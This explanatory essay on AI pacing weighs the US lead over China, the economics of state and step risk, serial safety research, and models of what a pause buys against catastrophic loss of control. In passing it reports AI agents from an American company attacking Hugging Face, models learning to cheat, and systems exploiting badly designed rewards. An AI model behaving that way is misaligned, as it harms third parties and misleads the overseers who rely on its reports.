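This result depends on assuming that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect everybody. A two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe under that assumption, but a 79 percent chance if the follower's development remains dangerous until it finishes too. So the careful side has to build AI safely first and also stop the other side from building it unsafely a few months later. People who make the lead argument often don't say how it would do that.

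### How far ahead is the United States?

Other estimates of the American lead are close to the AI Futures Project's. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the gap at "several months or more" and said limited access to compute was holding Chinese labs back.

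The gap may have narrowed. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a rough measure of how far behind China is. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, the largest open-weight model at the time. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi-K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Developers can choose which results to publish, so the true gap is probably somewhat wider than these results suggest.

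All these comparisons use released models, so the real lead could be longer if American companies are holding back stronger models than Chinese companies are. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told Time that the best metrics are unavailable.

A lead of a few months could also matter more later than it does now. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the second half of the gain in capability takes only about three months. If the follower stayed six months behind on the same path, the leader would finish before the follower was halfway. This makes the lead more valuable, but it also makes the leader less willing to give up any of it by slowing down.

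How long the lead lasts depends on how easily rivals can copy. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China accepts a lag for about ten years while it builds its chip industry. In the meantime, smuggled chips and stolen advances could keep the lag to one or two years instead of four or five.

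If that description is right, faster American progress also speeds up China's. Better security at American labs and stricter enforcement against chip smuggling would lengthen the lead without anyone having to go faster. People who want a lead for safety's sake should prefer these measures to speeding up AI progress in general.

Leads between companies are probably much shorter than the American lead over China. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites data from the coding tool Cursor in which the most-used model changed nearly every month in 2025. Popularity isn't the same as capability, but a company that can lose first place in a month has little time to slow down. Even if the United States is half a year ahead, a single American company can't slow down by that much, because its domestic competitors would pass it long before China did. The federal government could make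 use of the national lead by slowing all American developers together.

### The dispute over China in 2026

In September, after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, President Trump rejected the idea. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted "to keep it that way", because slowing down would let China catch up, TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* also quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

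The Chinese government didn't welcome the proposal either. Amodei had written in his September essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. According to TechRadar, Beijing called the appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. Open Magazine reports that China was promoting cooperation at the same time. China seems to object less to a slower pace than to a plan whose stated aims include keeping it behind.

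Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety and also to keep its export controls on chips, but the controls could make coordination harder. In November he repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and gave this as one reason to reject a pause. He can reasonably answer that the controls lengthen the American lead, and that a longer lead makes it less risky for the United States to slow down. But the Chinese government could see a slowdown on those terms as an American plan to stay in front permanently. If it believes that advanced AI would bring decisive military power, fear of a growing American lead might also drive it to espionage or sabotage.

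The fear of a Chinese lead is partly about tyranny. Anthropic describes a possible 2028 in which authoritarian regimes shape the rules for AI and use the best models for "automated repression at scale". That would be terrible, but it's a different danger from losing control of AI. A Chinese lead makes a loss of control more likely only if Chinese developers would be less careful than American ones, and the attack on Hugging Face in July came from an American company's agents. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, without offering evidence, that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

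The best reply to Trump is that a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. If the United States goes at full speed until it has built the most dangerous systems, it will have had no more time to make them safe than if China had been level with it all along. An unused lead might still help in an emergency, but only if the government is willing to slow down then, and Trump's objection that slowing down lets China catch up would apply just as well at that point.

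Some people also dispute that a country has to race whenever its rival does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) challenges the familiar argument that "if we don't build it, then they will". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other side does. Whether that is true of AI depends on how dangerous the race is.

The example payoffs in *Agreements Have a Clock* make it possible to see where the argument fails. A country values survival at 1 and full control over the future at another 4. If both countries race, each expects half the control and pays 0.8 in development costs. If one waits while the other races, it gets no control, pays 0.2 and faces a 20 percent chance of catastrophe:

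racing = (1 − chance of catastrophe) × 3 − 0.8

waiting = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

If the chance of catastrophe when both countries race is 40 percent, racing has a payoff of 1.0 and is better than waiting. At 60 percent, the payoff falls to 0.4, and the country does better to let its rival continue alone. The break-even point is about 53 percent. The payoffs are invented, but they show that "they will build it anyway" is a good reason to race only if joining in doesn't add too much to the danger.

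Even people who want to use the American lead to slow down disagree about whether it is long enough. In September Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, the United States could gain about a year by stopping. Gaining two years would probably require China's cooperation or a much longer lead.

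Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and says the American lead is "nowhere near that long" (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that sustained restraint of almost any kind requires international verification. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

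## Does moving faster shorten a dangerous period?

The disputes over overhangs, warnings and leads are mostly about how to have more time for safety work when it matters most. The remaining argument for speed is that if a catastrophe could happen in any year until the world reaches a safer level of technology, slower progress means more years in which it could happen.

Trammell, an economist, and Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, have tried to work out when moving faster shortens a dangerous period. Their paper, last revised in December 2025, is about technology in general, and about catastrophes that would cause human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

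### Fewer years at each level

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. A covers everything that affects the danger, from the ability to engineer viruses to the ability to make vaccines. Let δ(A) be the hazard rate at level A, and let v be the speed of progress in levels per year.

Climbing a small distance dA takes dA/v years, so it adds δ(A) × dA/v to the cumulative risk. Adding up all the small climbs from today's level onward gives

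H = ∫ (δ(A)/v) dA

The hazard rate at each level doesn't depend on speed, which appears only in the denominator. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level, which halves H.

Suppose the world faces a hazard rate of 2 percent a year for 20 years and is safe afterward. Then the cumulative hazard H is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 percent. At double speed, the dangerous period lasts ten years, H is 0.2, and the probability is about 18 percent.

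People living through such an acceleration might well think it was making things worse. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a year during the first half of the climb and 3 percent during the second half, which gives the same total as before.

| Chance of catastrophe | Original speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| In the first ten years | 10 percent | 18 percent |
| Over the whole period | 33 percent | 18 percent |

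The first decade is more dangerous at double speed because we reach the 3 percent levels sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow down, even when speeding up makes humanity more likely to survive in the long term.

The argument works only if the danger eventually fades. If the hazard rate never falls toward zero, H is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Stopping progress forever has the same result, because even a small hazard rate adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if the shock were repeated enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

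Some readers have taken this as an argument against any slowdown. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay on a business blog, argues that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That's true of a permanent freeze, but Amodei and Altman haven't proposed anything like one. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a thousand years of stagnation would carry a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, while a two-year pause would add about 0.2 percentage points.

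### Why richer societies might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second mechanism is meant to explain why the danger would fade, which the calculation above does not do. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Some economists have found a similar pattern in pollution, which rises while a country industrializes and falls once its people can afford to clean up. They call this an environmental Kuznets curve.

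*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how, in an earlier version of the model, faster growth makes each year more dangerous at first but may still be worthwhile because society gets rich enough to concentrate on safety sooner.

In the 2024 version of the paper, society could consume everything its technology allows, A, but chooses to consume only a fraction of it, x. The hazard rate is

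δ = constant × A^α × x^β

In the model, better technology raises the hazard rate, and giving up consumption lowers it. The model assumes that people can always lower the hazard rate by holding their consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. While society is poor, its best choice is to give up no consumption, so the hazard rate rises with technology. Once society is rich enough, the share of possible consumption that people keep starts to fall, and it eventually falls fast enough to bring the hazard rate down.

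Whether this is enough for long-term survival depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Cumulative risk is finite, and humanity has some chance of surviving, only if doubling everybody's consumption cuts the value of a further dollar by more than half. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence that the value falls by more than half.

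Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and puts today's hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year. The rate keeps rising for roughly another 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress would raise it by only about 0.7 percentage points, even on assumptions that favor speed, and a modest increase in the danger from AI would cancel that gain. They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so these figures are not forecasts.

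The mechanism also depends on someone choosing x well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments' response to existential risk is far from optimal.

A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum thread about a 2019 draft, raised the related problem that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, which they can fear however rich they are. The rivalry between the United States and China over AI looks more like this than like a household deciding how much to spend on smoke alarms.

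In the paper's model, growth reduces risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, so it is odd that people sometimes use the paper to argue against regulating AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their results don't support the view that society should never sacrifice much for safety, which they think one might read into the investor Marc Andreessen's writing.

### Taking risky steps faster

The argument so far concerns state risk. It doesn't carry over to step risk, because going faster doesn't remove any of the steps. Suppose the world has to take ten risky steps to reach safety, each with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent, whether the steps take five years or fifty.

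The economist Chad Jones compares his model of this kind to Russian roulette. If the player spins the cylinder before each pull of the trigger, ten pulls are equally dangerous whether they take an afternoon or a year, so the player can reduce the risk only by pulling the trigger fewer times or finding a safer gun.

*AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, please!, applies the 2024 paper to AI. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 reduces exposure to the danger. This is true if the danger comes from the years between steps, but the essay overlooks that if the steps themselves are the source of danger, the five-year plan is just as dangerous as the 20-year one.

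Going faster can also make the steps more dangerous. A security team that has to watch two new models at once might miss a warning that it would have noticed if the models had come one at a time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard rate proportional to v^ζ, where ζ (the Greek letter zeta) measures how sharply the danger rises with speed. The time needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/v, so

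step risk is proportional to v^ζ × 1/v = v^(ζ − 1)

The exponent ζ describes how steeply the hazard rate rises with speed. If ζ is 1, the hazard rate is proportional to speed, and speed doesn't change the total risk. Russian roulette works the same way, since the risk depends on how many times the trigger is pulled, not how quickly. If ζ is 2, the hazard rate rises with the square of speed. Doubling the speed then makes each year four times as dangerous and halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles.

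A dangerous period probably involves both kinds of risk. As an illustration, let today's speed be v = 1. At that speed, let h be the cumulative risk from time spent on the way, and let k be the cumulative risk from the steps, with ζ equal to 2. At any other speed,

H = h/v + kv

The safest speed is v = √(h/k), where the derivative, −h/v² + k, equals zero. At that speed, the two kinds of risk are equal. The table uses h = 0.4, from the earlier example of 2 percent a year for 20 years, and k = 0.1.

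| Speed | Years taken | State risk, h/v | Step risk, kv | Total, H | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 57 percent |
| Today's | 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 39 percent |
| Double | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33 percent |
| Four times | 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 39 percent |

Doubling the speed is safest here because most of the danger at today's speed comes from lingering. If k were 0.4, today's speed would be safest, and if k were 1.6, half of today's speed would be. The case for going faster therefore depends on lingering currently adding more danger than rushing does. In Gan's scenario for three competing AI labs, rushing adds much more danger than lingering.

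In a passage from the 2025 version that 2PM quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar conclusion in general terms. If the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, going faster can add risk beyond a certain speed, but the safest speed is never zero while any state risk exists.

Speed might raise step risk less than the table suggests, because some safety measures protect against many experiments at once. For example, monitoring sewage for new viruses costs about the same whether one laboratory or two are doing risky work, so if two experiments happen in the same year, paying for one year of monitoring covers both.

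In the 2024 model, this effect is strong enough that a brief acceleration usually lowers even step risk once society is already making sacrifices for safety. The paper warns that its formula overemphasizes the effect, which doesn't apply to safety equipment that every laboratory needs. Much AI safety work seems closer to laboratory equipment than to sewage monitoring, because developers have to test each new model separately.

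### Speeding up AI alone

The most important limit on the theorem is that it covers only a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together, including safety measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to show what can happen otherwise. Suppose the hazard rate is A multiplied by x, where x now falls with calendar time as policies and safety tools improve, no matter how fast technology advances:

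δ = A × x, where x = 1/(1 + t)²

Their result holds for a range of growth rates. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate falls as 1/(1 + t)^1.5. Its total over all future time is 2, so the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. If A grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate falls more slowly, as 1/(1 + t)^0.5, and its total grows without limit, so a catastrophe is eventually certain.

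Moving faster can lengthen the dangerous period if it doesn't also bring defenses sooner. Suppose AI will become dangerous in ten years, and working defenses will arrive in twelve no matter what AI developers do. If the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent a year in between, the total risk is about 4 percent. If developers speed up and AI becomes dangerous in five years, the dangerous period lasts seven years instead of two, and the total risk rises to about 13 percent.

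Faster AI progress is likely to be unbalanced in this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. It predicts that fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, while drug development and other work that needs slow or expensive experiments would speed up less. People would struggle to make decisions fast enough to keep up. If that's right, designing a dangerous virus on a computer could become much quicker while testing a vaccine on people still takes months.

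Supporters of faster progress can answer that AI will accelerate safety work too. In some areas it clearly can, since an AI model that finds security flaws in software can also help fix them. But people still have to install the fixes, and faster chips don't speed up treaties or new laws. The theorem therefore applies less to a defense the more that defense depends on slow institutions.

Advancing some technologies faster than others can also improve safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging technology for engineering viruses may reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research would. Someone who accepts their model can therefore want faster work on defenses and slower work on frontier AI.

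### Is the danger temporary?

Hurrying through a dangerous period makes sense only if a safer one follows. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought one might. He called the present a "time of perils" in which humanity has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. He thought some civilizations would learn in time and others would perish.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger is temporary. In *High risk, low reward*, he observes that people who think humanity is in great danger usually blame new technology. Future technology will be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the danger will grow. Those who expect the danger to fall need to explain how humanity will learn to manage much more dangerous inventions.

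Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual explanations of why the danger would fall. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, and the philosopher Toby Ord hopes it will acquire virtues such as patience. But the danger would have to fall by a large factor, and Thorstad thinks voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

The danger also has to be fairly short-lived for speed to help much. With a 20 percent risk of extinction each century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving two dangerous centuries, and doubling the speed raises that to 80 percent. If the danger would last 50 centuries, humanity almost certainly perishes at either speed, although doubling it raises the chance of survival from about one in 70,000 to one in 260.

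Thorstad considers the argument about wealth one of the best arguments that the danger is temporary, but has several objections to the version that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. It treated consumption as the source of the danger, whereas people who worry about AI and engineered viruses think the source is technology. It also assumed that society could make itself safer by moving workers and researchers into safety work. But extra workers can't stop a large asteroid with today's technology, and research on deflecting asteroids might help somebody aim one at Earth. Finally, all countries benefit when one of them reduces a global risk, so each would rather leave the expense to the others.

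Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it. They reply that Thorstad criticized an earlier model and that their new one is robust to his criticism. Their reply seems right about his first objection, because technology itself raises the hazard rate in the new model. It's less convincing about asteroids, since the new model still assumes that giving up enough growth will always reduce the danger, which is close to what Thorstad questions. They largely concede his last objection by listing optimal policy as an assumption.

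If the danger isn't temporary, faster progress can do harm even if it doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord imagines moving all progress ahead by a year. If humanity will end on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain a much better one.

But progress might itself cause the end, for instance by leading to a weapon that inevitably destroys everyone soon after its invention. In that case the end also comes a year earlier, and humanity loses a year. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, which brings the listener to the best songs sooner but means hearing one fewer song.

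Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about whether a catastrophe ever happens, so a year lost in this way doesn't count against speed. They note that acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy if a catastrophe is inevitable.

Ord takes no position on which kind of ending is more likely, and says he is not arguing that progress is bad. If progress as a whole brings the end closer, he thinks the best response may be to speed up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps to delay technology.

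### Could AI end other dangers sooner?

Thorstad's paper sets aside the possibility that AI might end the danger. A very capable AI system that did what people wanted might help them prevent pandemics and nuclear wars. Every year without it would then be another year of exposure to other risks, so building AI sooner could be safer even if building it is dangerous.

Bostrom considered this argument in his 2014 book and concluded that faster hardware progress was probably bad. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a big reason was that he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* calls his 2026 paper on timing a striking evolution in his thinking. The paper counts the 170,000 people who die every day among the harms of waiting, but those deaths don't threaten humanity's survival.

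Natural disasters give almost no reason to hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. Getting a perfect defense against them ten years sooner would therefore avoid less than a one-in-87,000 chance of extinction. The argument for moving faster depends on dangers that people create, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

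Open Philanthropy's *Differential technological development*, an early analysis by a charitable funder, put rough numbers on these. It started from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 percentage points from AI. The analysis spread the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe AI would eliminate the remaining risk.

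Having AI arrive a year sooner then removes 14 ÷ 85, or about 0.16 percentage points, of other risk. This makes the world safer unless it also raises the risk from AI from 5 percent to more than about 5.16 percent. In one example from the analysis, 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI. Each year of delay would then remove 0.125 points of AI risk but add 0.16 points of other risk, so going faster would be slightly safer.

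The answer changes if AI is the main danger. Suppose the risk from AI is 50 percent and all other risks total 5 percent. Speeding up AI by a year removes only about 0.06 percentage points of other risk. If another 20 years of research would halve the risk from AI, each year of delay removes 1.25 points of AI risk, about 20 times the other risk it adds. People who think AI is by far the greatest threat to humanity therefore can't use the other threats as a strong argument for speed.

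Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the survey's figures and listed many other problems with the model. The most serious is that other dangers won't be spread evenly over the century. If advanced AI is due in 2050 and some dangerous new manufacturing technology is due in 2060, getting AI in 2045 does nothing to reduce that danger. AI might also leave some dangers in place, since countries would still have nuclear weapons.

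One reader whose objections appear in *Superintelligence 27* thought Bostrom had underestimated dangers other than AI. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of a civilization spreading among them, so something must usually prevent that. If the obstacle is a disaster still ahead of humanity, it probably isn't a runaway AI, because an AI that spread through space would be visible too. Humanity should then worry more about whatever might destroy it before it builds AI.

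This is a weak reason to hurry. The obstacle might be far in the past, since life may hardly ever begin. A commenter also pointed out that an AI could destroy a civilization without then colonizing the universe.

*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the argument, raises a more practical objection. If the danger is low now but would peak at a high level when advanced AI arrives, waiting might be better than hurrying through the peak. Waiting forever would eventually be fatal, but a long wait might add little risk. At a hazard rate of 0.01 percent a year, waiting a century adds about one percentage point. That would be worthwhile if people used the century to make the arrival of AI even a few percentage points safer, but not if AI would be just as dangerous whenever it came.

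## How much safety does an extra month buy?

The main objection to faster progress is that researchers don't yet know how to make very capable AI safe and need time to find out. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that society might need "the option to buy time". But a delay only helps if people learn enough during it to outweigh any danger in waiting.

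### Why 2026 and not 2023?

Amodei's case for pacing starts from a question he thinks earlier proposals couldn't answer: "what would you do with the extra time?" He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models couldn't yet act coherently as agents, cheat or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers had very little to study. By September 2026 they had a lot, and AI had begun to speed up AI research so much that he feared capabilities would outrun people's ability to control them. He thinks an extra year or two, spent on alignment before models reach critical levels, could greatly reduce the risk.

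In November Amodei added that people can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices. One of his proposals is a *waiting period* of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of this length, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version that Anthropic is trying would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up throughout takeoff. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, gains only two or three days. All these figures are very uncertain.

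Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think several months is far too little. They think many years of slowdown are necessary, even after accounting for companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* asks whether the work might need 10 to 30 years, and whether Anthropic is prepared for a pause of a decade or more. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a different plan for each amount of time available. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, the US government one to three years, and a leading company's lead over its competitors two to nine months.

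Some of this disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. If each year of work halved the risk, a 20 percent risk would fall to 10 percent after one year but would need five years to fall below 1 percent. The rest is about how quickly safety research can progress.

### Research that more people can't speed up

Amodei's 2023 view assumes that safety research consists mostly of studying capable models. Nate Soares thinks some of the most important work is something other than studying capable models. In *A note about differential technological development*, he distinguishes *parallel* research, which goes faster with more people, from *serial* research, where each step can start only after the one before it is finished.

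Soares illustrates this with an invented project to align human-level AI that needs 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years. Four people could work on these at the same time, but adding more people wouldn't finish them any sooner.

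If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing it forward by two years would be fatal, even if researchers got all 900 years of parallel work in exchange. Soares thinks that people who advance capabilities to get better models to study are making roughly this trade.

He considers observing how current models behave to be mostly parallel work, since many people can do it at once. Finding the right concepts for understanding minds is more serial. In mathematics and physics, people often build a field on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas, sees how to replace them. If alignment needs several rounds of this, even a huge research effort in the last five years before dangerous AI would come too late.

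A commenter objected that these examples come from unusually serial fields, whereas engineering speeds up a lot when more people work on it, as in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, so engineers would have no agreed design to build. Both could be right about different parts of the work. Researchers developed training on human feedback through a few years of experiments, but after a decade they still haven't stopped AI systems from exploiting badly designed rewards.

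A third commenter asked whether building AI also has a serial part. If it does, safety researchers who help only with the parallel part of capability research may not bring dangerous AI much closer. Soares's argument is strongest if alignment is more serial than capability research, which is plausible but hard to test.

### Would AI researchers change this?

A company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher. The copies would help with parallel work, but on their own they would help a serial project no more than thousands of extra people would.

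Faster thinking would help more. Suppose one of Soares's 25-year pieces consists of 20 years of thinking and five years of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks as well as a person but 50 times as fast would cut the thinking to about five months. The whole piece would take about five and a half years, nearly all of it waiting.

Trammell (2026) makes a similar point about research in general in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. More chips let AI researchers run more experiments at once, but each training run still includes steps that have to happen in order.

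AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know, but copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He says hardly anyone has studied how much these limits matter, and proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

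The same limits apply to capability research, so the outcome depends on which kind of research AI speeds up more. If AI makes both ten times as fast, Soares's 26-year timeline shrinks to 2.6 years and his 25-year safety project to 2.5, so the project still finishes in time. If the safety work becomes only five times as fast, it takes five years and finishes 2.4 years too late.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks automated alignment research helps a lot. But he argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next one won't destroy humanity. A commenter on Soares's post called a version of this "alignment escape velocity", in which researchers use each generation of AI to help align the next without needing a complete theory. The commenter thought this would probably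 require developers to agree not to build anything more powerful than they knew how to align. So expecting AI to help with alignment is also a reason to go slowly once it can.

### The value of a month

Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tries to quantify this. Like Gan's model of competing labs, its main scenario starts from an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which here means that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

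A lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, these get 45, 50 and 5 percent. The hazard rate at any moment is

hazard rate = (danger from the current model + danger from advancing) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. In a normal month, researchers add 0.086 to S, which removes about 8.3 percent of all later danger. Because the knowledge lasts, a month of research early on protects against everything that follows.

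A pause therefore has a benefit and a cost. The lab learns something that makes the rest of development safer, but it spends longer with its current model, which might itself cause a catastrophe. For a short pause,

value of a month = mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative risk still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model for another month. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.386, so at the start

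value of a month = 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117

This lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points, from 75 percent to 72.

The same calculation gives very different answers later in the scenario:

| Pause begins | Benefit of learning, mA | Danger of waiting, w | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
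| Month 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Month 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of an extra month turns negative near month 16. By then the current model is dangerous to keep around, and less future danger remains for new knowledge to prevent.

These figures assume that the lab keeps safety research at its usual 5 percent of compute during the pause. If it also moves its capability researchers' compute to safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast, so m rises to 0.186. A 12-month pause at the start then gives

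cumulative risk = 1.386 × e^(−12 × 0.186) + 0.011 ≈ 0.16

probability = 1 − e^(−0.16) ≈ 0.15

The 0.011 is the danger from waiting. The pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent. With safety research at its usual level, the same pause leaves a 40 percent chance.

The inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75 percent figure and estimated that careful regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regulation as a year-long pause and works backward to find how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to reduce the risk that much. The 8.3 percent a month is therefore not independent evidence that time helps, and there is no reason to accept it without accepting the AI Futures Project's judgments.

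Other forecasters put the risk much lower. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent and safety research were just as productive, a month's pause at the start would lower that chance by about 0.8 percentage points instead of three.

It is more certain that an early pause reduces risk than how much it does. Waiting adds so little risk at the start of the scenario that a month's pause is worthwhile if safety research removes more than about 0.17 percent of later danger a month, a fiftieth of the assumed rate. But this assumes that early models are nearly harmless and that what people learn from them still applies to much stronger ones.

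### A year or a decade?

Gan also calculates how much time the lab would need to keep the danger below a fixed limit. The limit in the scenario is a hazard rate of 0.049 a month, which is about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each month. Without any safety knowledge, keeping the final model around would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months even if the lab put all its compute into safety, so the work would take at least 17 months.

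If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, the minimum time rises in proportion:

| Productivity of safety research | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| As assumed | 17 months |
| Half as high | 34 months |
| A quarter as high | Nearly 6 years |
| A tenth as high | About 14 years |

Amodei and Lifland could therefore agree about nearly everything else and still disagree about whether one year is enough or many are needed. Making the limit nearly 50 times as strict, at 0.001 a month, only doubles the minimum time, because each halving takes equally long. This assumes that safety research never runs into diminishing returns, which seems optimistic.

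If the lab can finish at most a year late, it has 30 months in all. It can't guarantee that it will stay below the original limit if safety research might be less than 57 percent as productive as assumed. No rule can fix this, because there isn't enough time to learn what the lab needs to know.

If productivity is 69 percent of what was assumed, the lab can meet both the limit and the deadline by spending a year entirely on safety research and then following its original development path a year late. The lab's compute quadruples during that year, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and the rest can go to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. But customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies would survive.

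Customers would lose much less if the lab knew more about how productive safety research is. If the lab could be sure that this research was at least as productive as assumed, it could spend seven and a half months on safety alone and then continue serving customers during development. Over five years, customers would lose 4 percent of the value of the lab's services instead of 13 percent.

### When safety research achieves nothing

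The case for speed is stronger when safety research is less effective. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only gives each dangerous model more time to cause a catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute stretches the 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, this delay raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

Safety research probably helps, but if it helps only a little, some ways of slowing down can still be harmful. The table compares rules that each delay development by up to a year, assuming in both columns that the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent.

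| Rule | Change if safety research is as productive as assumed | Change if it is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for safety and customers | −58.6 points | −15.3 points |
| Pause, with capability compute moved to safety | −54.8 points | −20.8 points |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | −12.3 points | −6.4 points |
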